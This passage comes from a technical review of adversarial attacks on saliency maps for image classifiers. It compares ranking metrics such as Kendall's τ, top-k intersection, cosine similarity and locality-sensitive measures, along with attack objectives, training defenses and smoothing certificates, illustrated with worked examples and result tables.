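The mismatch matters because a top-k attack targets very few of the pairs that τ counts. A map of 50,000 pixels has about 1.25 billion pairs, of which only 49 million combine a top-1,000 pixel with one outside the top 1,000. If an attack pushed every top-1,000 pixel below all the others and left the remaining pairs in order, top-k intersection would be zero, but τ would still be 0.92.

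A much lower τ must therefore come mostly from reordering pairs that the attack didn't target. On the flower photographs, which have 16,384 pixels, flipping all the targeted pairs would lower τ only to 0.77, assuming one score per pixel. The measured value was 0.50, so many pairs of fainter pixels must have changed order too. An attack designed to minimize τ could presumably lower it further, and the published values are best read as upper limits on the lowest τ an attacker could reach.

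Top-k figures also depend heavily on how many scores the map contains. Wang and Kong report an intersection of 47 percent and a τ of 0.17 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with k = 1,000. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so with one score per pixel the intersection could not fall below 97.6 percent. They must have scored each of the 3,072 color values separately. Two random rankings of that many values would overlap by about 33 percent, so the attack did more damage than one would infer from the 47 percent alone.

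### Cosine similarity as a substitute for Kendall's τ

Wang and Kong propose cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two maps treated as lists of numbers:

cos(I, I′) = Σ Iⱼ I′ⱼ / (‖I‖₂ ‖I′‖₂)

It changes smoothly with the scores and stays the same when all of them double. Their theorem links it to τ. Let Y be the original map and X and X′ two perturbed maps. The theorem assumes that

- the scores in Y are random and positive, and those in X and X′ are not negative;
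- a chain of steps leads from X to X′, and each step either swaps two scores or multiplies one score by a number between 0 and 1;
- no step raises the cosine with Y.

Then

E[τ(X, Y)] ≥ E[τ(X′, Y)]

where the average runs over the original maps Y that satisfy the cosine condition. On average, then, the perturbed map at the larger angle to the original also has the lower (or an equal) Kendall correlation with it.

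The proof checks one step at a time. Suppose a step swaps scores p and q in X, where xₚ > x_q. A swap doesn't change the length of X, so the cosine falls only if yₚ > y_q. X and Y agreed on the order of this pair before the swap and disagree afterward. The swap also affects pairs that include a pixel i ranked between p and q in X. Altogether, the number of agreements minus disagreements falls by

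2 + 2 Σᵢ [sign(yₚ − yᵢ) + sign(yᵢ − y_q)]

If there are no ties, each bracket is 2 when yᵢ lies between y_q and yₚ and 0 otherwise, so the total always falls by at least 2. The result for swaps is therefore stronger than the theorem, because it holds for every original map.

The averaging is necessary for the other kind of step. Suppose the step shrinks the highest score, x₁, until it is just below x₂. Only this pair changes order, and τ falls if y₁ > y₂. Wang and Kong show that the cosine condition implies y₁ ≥ K × y₂, where K is a positive number that depends on X and on the amount of shrinking. If K is at least 1, τ cannot rise. If K is smaller, y₁ may be less than y₂, but

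P(y₁ ≥ y₂ | y₁ ≥ K y₂) = P(y₁ ≥ y₂) / P(y₁ ≥ K y₂) ≥ ½

so τ falls at least as often as it rises. The last inequality requires each of the two scores to be equally likely to be the larger one. The theorem doesn't say so explicitly, but this is true if all the scores in Y are independent draws from the same distribution. In a real saliency map, neighboring pixels tend to have similar scores, so independence is doubtful.

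Wang and Kong also assume that the chain of steps exists. In simulations with up to 10 dimensions, they found one at least 80 percent of the time, and they argue that the number of possible chains grows rapidly with the size of the map. In a separate simulation comparing a fixed list of 10,000 numbers with 1,000 random lists, cosine and τ clearly rose together.

But an attacker has one original map, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover a single map. In an invented example, the original has four pixels, with scores of 0.70, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08.

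| Perturbed map | Scores | Cosine with original | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 | 0.997 | 0 |
| B | 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.888 | 1 |

For an attack on the cosine, map B would be a better result than map A, even though map B leaves the ranking unchanged. Map A reverses the order of the three fainter pixels but hardly changes the angle, which depends mostly on the brightest pixel.

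The example satisfies the theorem's conditions. Shrinking map A's scores one at a time, from last to first, can produce a scaled-down copy of map B, with the cosine falling from 0.997 to 0.995, 0.991, 0.986 and finally 0.888. The first step reduces the last score from 0.12 to 0.024 and raises τ from 0 to 0.67. The theorem allows such exceptions because it only describes an average over original maps.

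Wang and Kong argue that cosine similarity is a better substitute than ℓ1 distance or Pearson's correlation. They show three perturbed maps that have the same ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between scores) from the original but very different Kendall correlations, and cosine similarity reflects these differences. They also object that Pearson's correlation is unstable when all the scores are nearly equal, since a tiny change can move it from near 1 to near −1.

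That objection is less persuasive for an attack than for training. Consider a nearly flat map with scores of 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23. Reversing their order lowers both Pearson's correlation and τ to −1, but the cosine only falls to 0.992. Pearson's correlation is unstable here because the ranking is unstable. In the 10,000-dimensional simulation, though, Pearson's correlation tracked τ less closely than the cosine did.

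Wang and Kong define an attack that maximizes 1 − cos(I(x), I(x + δ)) for integrated gradients, but they don't run it. Even in training, they save computation by reusing images that other methods had optimized to disturb the prediction. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a cosine attack lowers τ more than a top-k attack does. The 2026 attack of Mehrpanah and colleagues does optimize the angle between the maps, because it maximizes the distance between them after scaling each to unit length.

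Like the center attack, a cosine attack must perturb the image slightly before its first gradient step, because the cosine is at its maximum of 1 for the unaltered image and its gradient there is zero. Pearson's correlation has the same problem, yet the algorithm Ivankay and colleagues published starts from the unaltered image. The top-k surrogate usually has a nonzero gradient there.

### Ranking thickness and the attack on pairwise gaps

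Cosine similarity compares whole maps. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, start instead from the gap between two pixels' scores:

h(x, i, j) = Iᵢ(x) − Iⱼ(x)

They number the pixels from highest to lowest original score, so that h is positive for i < j until a perturbation swaps the two. To measure how firmly a pair keeps its order, they draw a perturbed image x′ from a distribution around x and follow the straight line x(t) = (1 − t)x + t x′ from one to the other. The pair's ranking thickness is the average fraction of the line on which the order holds:

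Θ̃(i, j) = E[ ∫₀¹ 1[h(x(t), i, j) ≥ 0] dt ]

The inner bracket is 1 when the order holds and 0 when it doesn't, so it has the same useless gradient as a rank. Chen and colleagues therefore replace it with the gap itself:

Θ(i, j) = E[ ∫₀¹ h(x(t), i, j) dt ]

Suppose a pair of pixels starts with a gap of 0.020, and the gap falls steadily along one such line to −0.005. The pixels keep their order for the first 80 percent of the line, so Θ̃ = 0.8 if this is the only perturbed image. The average gap is Θ = 0.0075. Both values look reassuring, although the pixels' order has reversed by the end of the line.

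To first order, a perturbation δ changes the gap by (Hᵢ − Hⱼ)·δ, where Hᵢ is row i of the input Hessian. A pair is easy to flip if its gap is small or the two pixels' gradients respond very differently to the image. Chen and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the thickness for perturbations of Euclidean length up to ε:

Θ(i, j) ≥ h(x, i, j) − (ε/2) ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖₂

Because users mostly look at the brightest pixels, Chen and colleagues average Θ only over pairs of one top-k pixel and one other pixel. A map of d pixels has k(d − k) such pairs. For d = 50,000 and k = 1,000, these are the 49 million pairs counted earlier, and the average omits the other 1.2 billion or so, 96 percent of the total.

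Their attack, called ERAttack, minimizes the sum of these gaps in the perturbed map. If B is the original top-k set, the sum simplifies to

Σ (Iᵢ − Iⱼ) = (d − k) × Σ Iᵢ − k × Σ Iⱼ, with i in B and j outside it

A program can calculate this from two totals and never has to list the pairs. On a normalized map, the top pixels hold a share s and the others hold 1 − s, so the sum becomes

(d − k)s − k(1 − s) = ds − k

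Since d and k are fixed, minimizing the gaps is the same as minimizing s, which is what the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues does. The two attacks therefore have the same objective on normalized maps.

Chen and colleagues don't normalize their maps, though. They use the gradient of the class probability P, so an attack can reduce the gaps by shrinking every feature's score. In a two-class network, this gradient equals P(1 − P) times the gradient of the difference between the class scores. If the gradient of that difference stays the same, raising P from 0.90 to 0.99 makes every gap about nine times smaller without changing any ranks. Chen and colleagues require the prediction to stay nearly the same, which limits how much an attack can shrink the gaps this way.

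The table compares ERAttack with an attack that maximizes the squared distance between the two maps. It shows the average top-k intersection for ordinarily trained networks. The MNIST and brain-network models compare two inputs instead of classifying one.

| Data | k | ERAttack | Squared-distance attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (tabular) | 8 | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Bank (tabular) | 8 | 83.0% | 94.0% |
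| COMPAS (tabular) | 8 | 84.2% | 99.7% |
| MNIST (digits) | 50 | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50 | 66.5% | 68.3% |
| ADHD (brain networks) | 50 | 45.5% | 81.1% |
| BP (brain networks) | 50 | 69.4% | 88.9% |

ERAttack did at least as much damage as the squared-distance attack on all seven datasets. Chen and colleagues conclude that the squared-distance attack can't effectively change the ranking of the top features and may give a false impression of robustness. The brain-network results support this strongly, but on CIFAR-10 the difference was less than 2 percentage points. The squared-distance attack may be weaker partly because it also rewards changes that don't affect the ranking, such as doubling every score. The comparison includes neither a cosine attack nor the original top-k attack.

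These figures aren't comparable with results for ε = 8, because both attacks limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports a total budget of 5 for the attack on CIFAR-10, in 100 steps of 0.05 each, on images with normalized pixel values.

Minimizing the sum can also fail to change the ranking, because the attack may reach a point where no small step lowers the sum even though no pair has flipped (as noted in the 2022 paper). For their theoretical analysis, Chen and colleagues therefore treat each gap as a separate objective. Their algorithm looks for a step that reduces all the gaps at once. If it gets stuck before any pair flips, it drops the gaps it can't reduce and continues with the rest. They prove a limit on the number of steps before the algorithm flips a pair or stops, but the limit is proportional to the number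 of pairs. With 49 million pairs, it is of little use for estimating how long a real attack would take.

Thickness helped predict how hard a map was to attack. For a network trained on the COMPAS data with their defense, the number of steps ERAttack needed to flip the first pair of features correlated much more strongly with thickness than with the size of the Hessian.

### What each objective rewards

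In another invented example, k = 2 and the map's pixels score 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08. Each altered map below swaps one pair of neighbors in the ranking.

| Swapped ranks | Share of original top two | Average gap | Cosine | Top-2 intersection | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.000 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.889 | 100% | 0.67 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.910 | 50% | 0.67 |
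| 3 and 4 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.996 | 100% | 0.67 |

Kendall's τ is the same for all three swaps, and so is Spearman's ρ, at 0.80. The top-k surrogate and the average gap change only for the swap across the cutoff. The cosine changes most when the two brightest pixels swap, which doesn't affect the top-2 set, and barely changes when the two faintest swap. In a large map, most pairs consist of two faint pixels, so these pairs matter most for τ, but none of the substitutes gives an attacker much reason to reorder them.

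An objective closer to τ would pass each gap through a function that levels off, such as tanh(h/T), where T is a small positive number. Large gaps then count as about 1 or −1, much as they do in τ, and the sum no longer reduces to two totals. The gradient comes mostly from pairs whose scores differ by no more than a few times T, which are the easiest to flip. If T is too small, the gradient almost disappears again. For 50,000 pixels, the full sum would have about 1.25 billion terms, but an attacker could sample pairs at random at each step.

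### Differentiable sorting

Differentiable sorting is another way to approximate the ranking. Ordinary sorting corresponds to a permutation matrix, a square table of zeros and ones that assigns each pixel to one rank. A soft permutation matrix uses fractions instead, so a pixel can be mostly in rank 1,000 and partly in rank 1,001. These fractions change smoothly with the scores. Adding up a pixel's fractions for the first k ranks gives its degree of membership in the top k.

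*Learn to Rank* (2026) uses this method to learn attributions rather than attack them. It optimizes deletion and insertion, two standard tests of a map's quality that remove or add pixels in order of importance and track the network's output. With hard sorting, neither test provides a useful gradient for the attribution scores.

An attacker could use the same soft memberships to build a smooth version of top-k intersection by adding up the new memberships of the original top k pixels and dividing by k. Soft ranks would likewise give a smooth version of Spearman's ρ. There doesn't appear to be a published attack of this kind yet. Memory may be one obstacle, because a full soft permutation matrix for 50,000 pixels has 2.5 billion entries and takes 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. An attack on a smaller map, or on groups of pixels, would need far less memory.

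A smooth ranking would not help a gradient-based attack if the attribution method itself makes abrupt choices. In November 2026, Myana and colleagues ran such attacks on three path-based methods, including integrated gradients, but left out guided integrated gradients, which decides at each point of its path which features to change next. These decisions make the map jump as the image changes, so the researchers considered a gradient-based search for the worst case ill-posed.

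## Networks trained to resist the attack

Ghorbani et al. released code for their attack, and researchers soon began using it to test defenses. *Robust Attribution Regularization* trained networks to keep their maps stable and measured success with the top-k attack. Singh et al. and Sarkar et al. copied that paper's settings to make their results comparable, and the attack became a benchmark.

### The shared test

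For CIFAR-10, the benchmark runs the top-k attack on integrated gradients with k = 100, a budget of 8/255 (8 brightness levels) and 50 iterations with a step size of 1/255. *Robust Attribution Regularization* used these settings for traffic-sign images, which are also 32 × 32, but has no CIFAR-10 experiment. Singh and colleagues applied them to CIFAR-10, attacking 1,000 random test images and reporting the average top-100 intersection and Kendall's τ.

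The newer attack runs a shorter search than the original, which takes 300 steps of half the size, enough for a pixel value to cross the allowed range almost nine times. In the newer attack, a pixel value can reach the limit in 8 steps and then cross the range fewer than three times, so the attack has less opportunity to undo early mistakes. The main results also cover only one attribution method and one perturbation budget, and they omit random sign noise, the control in the original experiments.

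The settings vary for other datasets. For flower photographs, the attack uses k = 1,000 and 100 steps. For handwritten digits, its budget is 0.3 of the full brightness range, or about 76 brightness levels per pixel, which is nearly ten times the budget for photographs and probably visible. On the digits, the attack pushes down the top 200 pixels, but the reported intersection counts only the top 100.

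### What each objective penalizes

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to minimize a loss ℓ, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training, the standard defense against label attacks, minimizes the loss on the worst nearby image x′ instead of on the original image x. *Robust Attribution Regularization* adds a penalty based on integrated gradients:

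minimize over θ: E[ ℓ(x) + λ × max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁ ]

The maximum runs over all images x′ within the budget, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. IG(x, x′) attributes the change in the loss between the two images to individual pixels, with the original image x as the baseline. The ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute values of these attributions.

Integrated gradients attributions sum to the total change in loss, ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x). If λ = 1 and the penalty uses this sum instead of the sum of absolute values, the objective becomes ℓ(x) + max[ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)] = max ℓ(x′), which is the adversarial training objective. Training with the absolute penalty differs from adversarial training when contributions cancel. If one pixel raises the loss by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the net change used in adversarial training is 0, but the absolute penalty is 6.

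The attributions depend on the gradients of the loss. Lowering the penalty flattens the loss around the image, so an attacker has smaller gradients to rearrange. This affects the ranking only indirectly, because features can still change order when their gradients are small.

*Robust Attribution Regularization* proves that, for a single-layer network, the absolute penalty with λ = 1 gives the same objective as adversarial training. The two are equal because the worst perturbation pushes every pixel's contribution in the same direction, so the contributions don't cancel.

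A second version of the objective also replaces ℓ(x) with the loss on the perturbed image. In both versions, each update first searches for a damaging image and then adjusts the weights. The optimization was far from complete. On handwritten digits, training with the first version ended with a loss that was typically about 1 and a penalty still between 10 and 20.

Singh and colleagues start from the triangle inequality. If g(x) is the gradient of the correct class's score, then

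‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ‖g(x) − x‖ + ‖δ‖

The first two terms on the right measure how much the gradient map differs from the image itself. If the map closely resembles the image before and after the perturbation, it can't change much, because the image hardly changes. The training loss compares directions, since gradients and pixel values have different scales:

log(1 + exp(d_correct − d_rival))

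Here d_correct is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the image and the gradient map of the correct class, and d_rival is the same distance for the highest-scoring wrong class. Minimizing the loss makes the correct class's map resemble the image more than the wrong class's map does.

On CIFAR-10, matching the correct class's map to the image gave a top-100 intersection of 91 percent under attack, and the full loss gave 93 percent. Penalizing changes in the gradient directly gave only 75 percent. But a map can also be stable because it copies the photograph. Sarkar and colleagues argue that forcing the map to resemble the image moves importance away from the object when the object is darker than its background.

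The proposed training objective adds two penalties to the loss on a perturbed image. The first favors a concentrated saliency map for the correct class and an even one for the highest-scoring wrong class. A concentrated map probably has larger gaps between its top pixels and the rest, so an attacker has to shift more importance to change which pixels rank highest. The second penalizes any change that opposes a pixel's original attribution, and weights changes in the same direction by the pixel's original importance.

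### How much the training helped

The table shows top-k intersection and Kendall's τ after the attack. All the networks are Wide ResNets, a family of image networks with many channels per layer. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Singh and colleagues | Sarkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.3%, 0.49 | 69.0%, 0.72 | 92.9%, 0.92 | |
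| SVHN | 60.4%, 0.57 | 39.7%, 0.56 | 61.4%, 0.73 | |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 68.7%, 0.76 | 86.1%, 0.88 | 92.0%, 0.89 | 92.1%, 0.95 |
| Flower | 38.2%, 0.56 | 80.8%, 0.84 | 79.8%, 0.85 | 95.5%, 0.98 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack displaced about 60 of the top 100 features in the ordinary network and 7 in the one Singh and colleagues trained for stable maps. Adversarial training achieved a little over half of that improvement, although its objective doesn't include map stability. On the house-number images, however, adversarial training lowered the intersection by 21 points and left τ almost unchanged, so it doesn't reliably protect the ranking.

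The last column may look slightly better than it should because it shows medians from Sarkar and colleagues, while the other columns show averages from Singh and colleagues. A few images with badly disrupted maps would lower the average but hardly affect the median.

The choice of network also makes a large difference. On the flower photographs, the smaller ordinary network in *Robust Attribution Regularization* kept 8 percent of its top 1,000 features, compared with 38 percent for the ordinary Wide ResNet. Adversarial training raised the smaller network's figure to 56 percent, and the second version of the attribution penalty raised it to 66 percent. Singh and colleagues list the 66 percent beside the results for their larger networks, where adversarial training alone reaches 81 percent, so the comparison mixes the effects of training method and network.

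Training networks to resist the attack lowered their accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 95.3 percent to 87.3 percent with adversarial training and to 89.8 percent with the method of Singh and colleagues. All these datasets are small, and the advantage of adversarial training reportedly disappears on larger ones, as the next section explains.

### A larger learning rate instead of a penalty

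These defenses all make training slower, because each update includes a search for a damaging image, second derivatives, or both. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that a larger learning rate can provide much of the same protection at almost no cost. They measure the sensitivity of an attribution method e as

max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of ‖e(x)/‖e(x)‖ − e(x′)/‖e(x′)‖‖ − γ × ‖l(x) − l(x′)‖

where x′ = x + δ and l lists the log-probabilities of all the classes. The first term equals 2 sin(α/2), where α is the angle between the two maps. The second penalizes changes in the output, but γ is only 0.0001, so it discourages a change of label without ruling it out.

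Suppose the loss forms a valley with curvature κ around the best value of a single weight. If the weight is off by w, a gradient step with learning rate η leaves it off by (1 − ηκ)w. With η = 0.1 and κ = 15, the error halves at each step while alternating in sign. With κ = 25, it grows by half at each step, and the weight leaves the valley. Training can therefore settle only where κ is below 2/η, so a larger learning rate rules out sharper valleys. For stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, earlier theory gives a similar limit on the sum of the curvatures over all directions, under idealized conditions.

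This concerns how the loss responds to the weights, whereas a saliency map depends on how the output responds to the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two with a known inequality. Roughly, the largest curvature with respect to the image is at most 2/(ηc), where c depends on the network's layers. If c doesn't fall as η rises, this upper bound decreases.

A lower ceiling doesn't guarantee lower curvature. In the proof, the gap between the ceiling and the actual curvature also narrows as the learning rate grows, which works against the claimed effect. The proposition gives a reason to expect the trend, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the experiments.

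The following results are for simple gradient maps of a ResNet-50 trained on Imagenette. Lower sensitivity means a more stable map.

| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity to the attack | Sensitivity to random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Penalty on the size of the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 0.15 |

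Adversarial training reduced the average angle between the maps before and after the attack from about 35 degrees to 12, and the larger learning rate reduced it to 6. The gradient penalty did almost as well but made training about four times slower. The larger learning rate also reduced sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.05 for integrated gradients and to 0.04 for DeepLIFT.

"Ordinary" here means a cautious learning rate, which Mehrpanah and colleagues chose so that every competing method could train without diverging. Someone who already trains with a large learning rate may have less to gain. The networks were also trained from scratch on ten classes, so the results may not apply to large pretrained networks.

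Training the vision transformer ViT-B/16 was unstable with a large learning rate in every layer. Using a rate ten times smaller for the final classification layer solved this, and sensitivity fell from 0.11 to 0.07, compared with 0.08 for adversarial training.

### Attention maps do not benefit in the same way

In transformers, attention weights determine how much each patch of the image draws on every other patch, and some researchers use these weights as importance scores to make another kind of map. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that training methods that stabilize gradient maps often fail to stabilize attention maps, and can make them worse.

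Softmax makes each set of attention weights add up to 1, so the most an attack can change the map depends on how concentrated those weights can become. Entropy measures this concentration and is lower when the weights are more concentrated. For example, if four patches have nearly even weights of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, swapping the first two moves the map by a distance of 0.06. If the weights are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the same swap moves it by 1.36.

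Larger learning rates lowered the entropy, producing more concentrated maps, which are easier to read but can also move farther. At the smallest rate tested, every layer averaged 5.3, equivalent to even attention over about 200 positions. At the largest, the layer averages ranged from 4.0 to 4.9, equivalent to about 55 to 130 positions.

The proof only sets an upper limit on the change, so low entropy allows a large shift but doesn't guarantee one. In the experiments, sensitivity did rise as the weights became more concentrated. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to add up to 1, the larger learning rate stabilized attention maps too. The result depended heavily on which function they chose, and replacing softmax prevents a network from reusing pretrained weights.

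### Sparser maps can be less stable relative to the output

Adversarial training can also make saliency maps sparser. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels are equally important and approaches 1 when a few hold all the importance. For simple gradient maps on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index from 0.49 to 0.68. The maps also changed less when the researchers added Gaussian noise to the images.

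However, adversarial training worsened a second stability score, relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the network's output. A high value means the map changes a lot while the output changes little. The score rose in all six comparisons, which covered three datasets and two attribution methods. For simple gradient maps, it rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST.

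The score divides the change in the map by the change in the network's output, so a higher score after adversarial training doesn't necessarily mean that the maps moved farther. Adversarial training is designed to keep the output steady, which shrinks the number that the score divides by. Suppose a perturbation changes an ordinary network's map by 0.10 and its output by 0.05, a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces those changes to 0.08 and 0.02, the map is steadier but the ratio has doubled to 4. A clinician comparing two heatmaps with the same label would care more about the change in the map. Bhusal and colleagues also tested random noise, not an optimized attack.

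Sparsity may help explain why adversarial training often improves top-k intersection more than rank correlation. A few pixels that stand out are hard to displace, but the many faint ones may still be easy to reorder. On handwritten digits, for example, *Robust Attribution Regularization* found that adversarial training raised the intersection from 47 to 63 percent but the rank correlation τ only from 0.18 to 0.24.

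Bhusal and colleagues recovered part of the lost output stability by blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, the blur lowered the output stability score (lower is more stable) for simple gradient maps from 13.12 to 11.77, still above the ordinary network's 11.03. In a study, 65 graduate students rated their trust in the maps on a five-point scale. The average was 2.02 for maps from ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with the blur added. People may therefore trust a map more after such training whether or not it would withstand an attack.

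### Would the resistance survive a better attack?

An attack gives only an upper limit on how similar the maps are in the worst case, because a better attack might find a more damaging perturbation. A network can score well because few damaging perturbations exist, or because its gradients no longer lead the attack to them. The second case is called gradient masking and has a long history in work on label attacks. Singh and colleagues note that several defenses failed once attackers adapted to them.

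They checked their own CIFAR-10 network for masking with a 500-step attack and a search that uses no gradients. Accuracy was 37.2 percent under the first and 44.7 percent under the second, compared with 37.6 percent under the standard 40-step attack. These results suggest that masking doesn't explain the network's resistance to label changes, but they don't test the saliency map. To change the map, an attacker has to follow second derivatives or search without them.

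Another of their experiments, a targeted attack meant to make each map resemble the map of a different image, gives more reason for doubt.

| CIFAR-10 network | Top-k intersection, untargeted attack | Top-k intersection, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 69.0% | 31.8% |
| Singh and colleagues | 92.9% | 70.6% |

The targeted attack displaced far more of the top pixels, even though it was designed to imitate another map rather than to displace as many as possible. If both attacks had the same budget, the standard test must have missed much stronger perturbations. Singh and colleagues do not give the targeted attack's budget, so it may have been larger. Their network still did much better than the adversarially trained one, which suggests some of its resistance is real.

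The results of Mehrpanah and colleagues have a similar problem. On the network trained with a larger learning rate, random perturbations changed the simple gradient map by 0.15, while the attack changed it by only 0.10. Random perturbations also had a larger effect than the attack with the gradient penalty. The most extreme case came from replacing the activation function with a smoother one after training, where the attack changed the map by 0.00 and random perturbations changed it by 0.13.

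Either the random perturbations were larger or the attack missed much stronger ones, as with the odd integrated gradients result on the ordinary ResNet-50. The attack took 10 steps of size 0.01 within a radius of 1. If each step was 0.01 long, the attack could cover at most a tenth of the radius, and the reported worst case is too optimistic.

The benefit of the larger learning rate appears smaller when measured with random perturbations than with the attack. The improvement was about a third (from 0.23 to 0.15) with random perturbations and more than four fifths with the attack. For Grad-CAM maps, average sensitivity to random perturbations even rose, from 0.01 to 0.05, although the results varied widely between images.

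A stronger test would run the attack for hundreds of steps from many random starting points, on the map the user will see. It would also include a search without gradients, such as the genetic algorithm of Huang and colleagues, and report the effect of random noise of the same size as a check. An attacker who knows the defense could also adapt the objective. For instance, if the network was trained to concentrate its maps, targeting the few pixels nearest the cutoff for the top set might work better than lowering the set's total importance.

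### What a certificate adds

A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated radius can reduce the similarity between the original and perturbed inputs' saliency maps below a given value. This lower limit holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. The best known attack gives an upper limit, and the true worst-case similarity lies between the two.

Wang and Kong's 2024 paper on uniformly smoothed attributions provides a robustness certificate that doesn't depend on how the network was trained. Their method averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of an image, drawn uniformly from a ball around it. It guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the smoothed maps before and after any perturbation up to a given Euclidean length.

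A simple bound shows why averaging can give a guarantee. The original and perturbed images each have a ball of noisy copies around them, and the two balls overlap. Let q be the share of each ball that lies in the overlap. The copies in the overlap contribute the same amount to both averages, so only the remaining share, 1 − q, can differ. If every individual map has nonnegative scores and length 1, the two averages can be at most √2 × (1 − q) apart. If the smoothed map of the original image has length m, then

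cos ≥ √(1 − 2(1 − q)²/m²)

as long as √2 × (1 − q) is smaller than m.

For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, suppose the noise typically changes each value by 8 brightness steps and m is 0.8. The bound then gives the following guarantees.

| Euclidean length of the perturbation, in brightness steps | Overlap q | Guaranteed cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.98 |
| 8 | 62% | 0.74 |
| 16 | 32% | none |
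| 443 (every value changes by 8) | almost 0% | none |

The last row gives results for the full budget of the shared test. The noise is as large as the attack in each pixel value, but the guarantee covers only perturbations that are far shorter overall. In thousands of dimensions, a small shift separates the two balls almost completely. A tighter proof would give better numbers but couldn't remove the separation. Larger noise extends the guarantee but blurs the explanation, because the average then includes maps of images that look less like the original.

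The guarantee applies only to the smoothed map, so it does not protect users who look at the ordinary gradient map. In practice, software estimates the average from a finite number of noisy copies, which adds sampling error and takes at least one backward pass per copy.

A high cosine similarity also doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, because it tracks Kendall's τ only on average. Gu and colleagues' certificate protects the set of top positions directly, but on their "no entry" sign it probably covered only changes of about a quarter of one brightness step per pixel.

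## When random noise looks as strong as the attack: measuring with pixel location

Top-k intersection and rank correlation compare two maps pixel by pixel without accounting for where the pixels are. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2023; published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2024), Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue that this makes harmless changes look so serious that a random perturbation can seem as strong as the established attacks. If they are right, some of the fragility reported since 2017 comes from how researchers measured it.

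### Noise under the usual metrics

To support the claim, Kamath and colleagues added random sign noise to images and compared integrated gradients maps before and after. They used normally trained networks with the architectures from *Robust Attribution Regularization*, such as a small LeNet-type network for handwritten digits and a ResNet for flower photographs. One version of the test used a separate random pattern for each image, and the other used the same pattern for all of them. The table shows top-k intersection, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ, with k = 1,000 for the flowers and 100 for the other datasets.

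| Dataset | ε | Separate pattern for each image | One pattern for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76 | 75%, 0.53, 0.43 | 59%, 0.48, 0.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 26 | 54%, 0.68, 0.52 | 53%, 0.72, 0.57 |
| GTSRB | 8 | 82%, 0.94, 0.81 | 93%, 0.99, 0.92 |
| Flower | 8 | 82%, 0.96, 0.83 | 93%, 0.99, 0.93 |

Noise displaced many top pixels, especially on the clothing images, where nearly half dropped out. But this experiment didn't include an optimized attack, so it can't show that noise is as strong as one.

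The paper's other results, which do include the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues, support a much narrower claim. The top-k attack did more damage than noise on all four datasets tested. Noise did more damage than the center attack only on Fashion-MNIST, where noise left 54 percent of the top pixels in place and the center attack left 56 percent. On MNIST, the single shared pattern came close to the center attack, leaving 59 percent in place compared with the center attack's 58 percent.

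The rank correlations aren't an independent check on top-k intersection, because they also ignore pixel location. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite the paper when they warn that correlated robustness measures can mislead.

### When importance moves to the next pixel

A strip of 20 pixels might show a leaf in pixels 3 to 10 and background in the rest. The four highest-scoring pixels are 3, 5, 7 and 9. A perturbation shifts the importance of each of these pixels right by one, so the new top four are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Top-4 intersection falls from 100 percent to zero, although the map still marks the same leaf. The intersection would also be zero if a perturbation moved all the importance to background pixels 13, 15, 17 and 19.

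The example depends on the top pixels being scattered. If they formed a solid 30 × 30 square, moving the square by one pixel would leave 97 percent of them in the top set. Gradient maps tend to be grainy, so small shifts can remove many more pixels from the top set.

Kamath and colleagues propose to count a pixel as kept if a top pixel of the other map lies within a small window around it. They call the resulting measures LENS, for "locality-sensitive". Let S be the original top-k set, T the new one, and N(S) all the pixels that lie within w rows and w columns of a pixel in S. Each window is then 2w + 1 pixels wide, and the two main measures are

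LENS-precision = |S ∩ N(T)| / k

LENS-recall = |T ∩ N(S)| / k

LENS-precision is the share of original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby. LENS-recall is the share of new top pixels that have an original one nearby. With w = 0, both equal top-k intersection.

On the strip, w = 1 gives the following results.

| New top four | Top-4 intersection | LENS-precision | LENS-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
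| 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 4, 13, 15, 17 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
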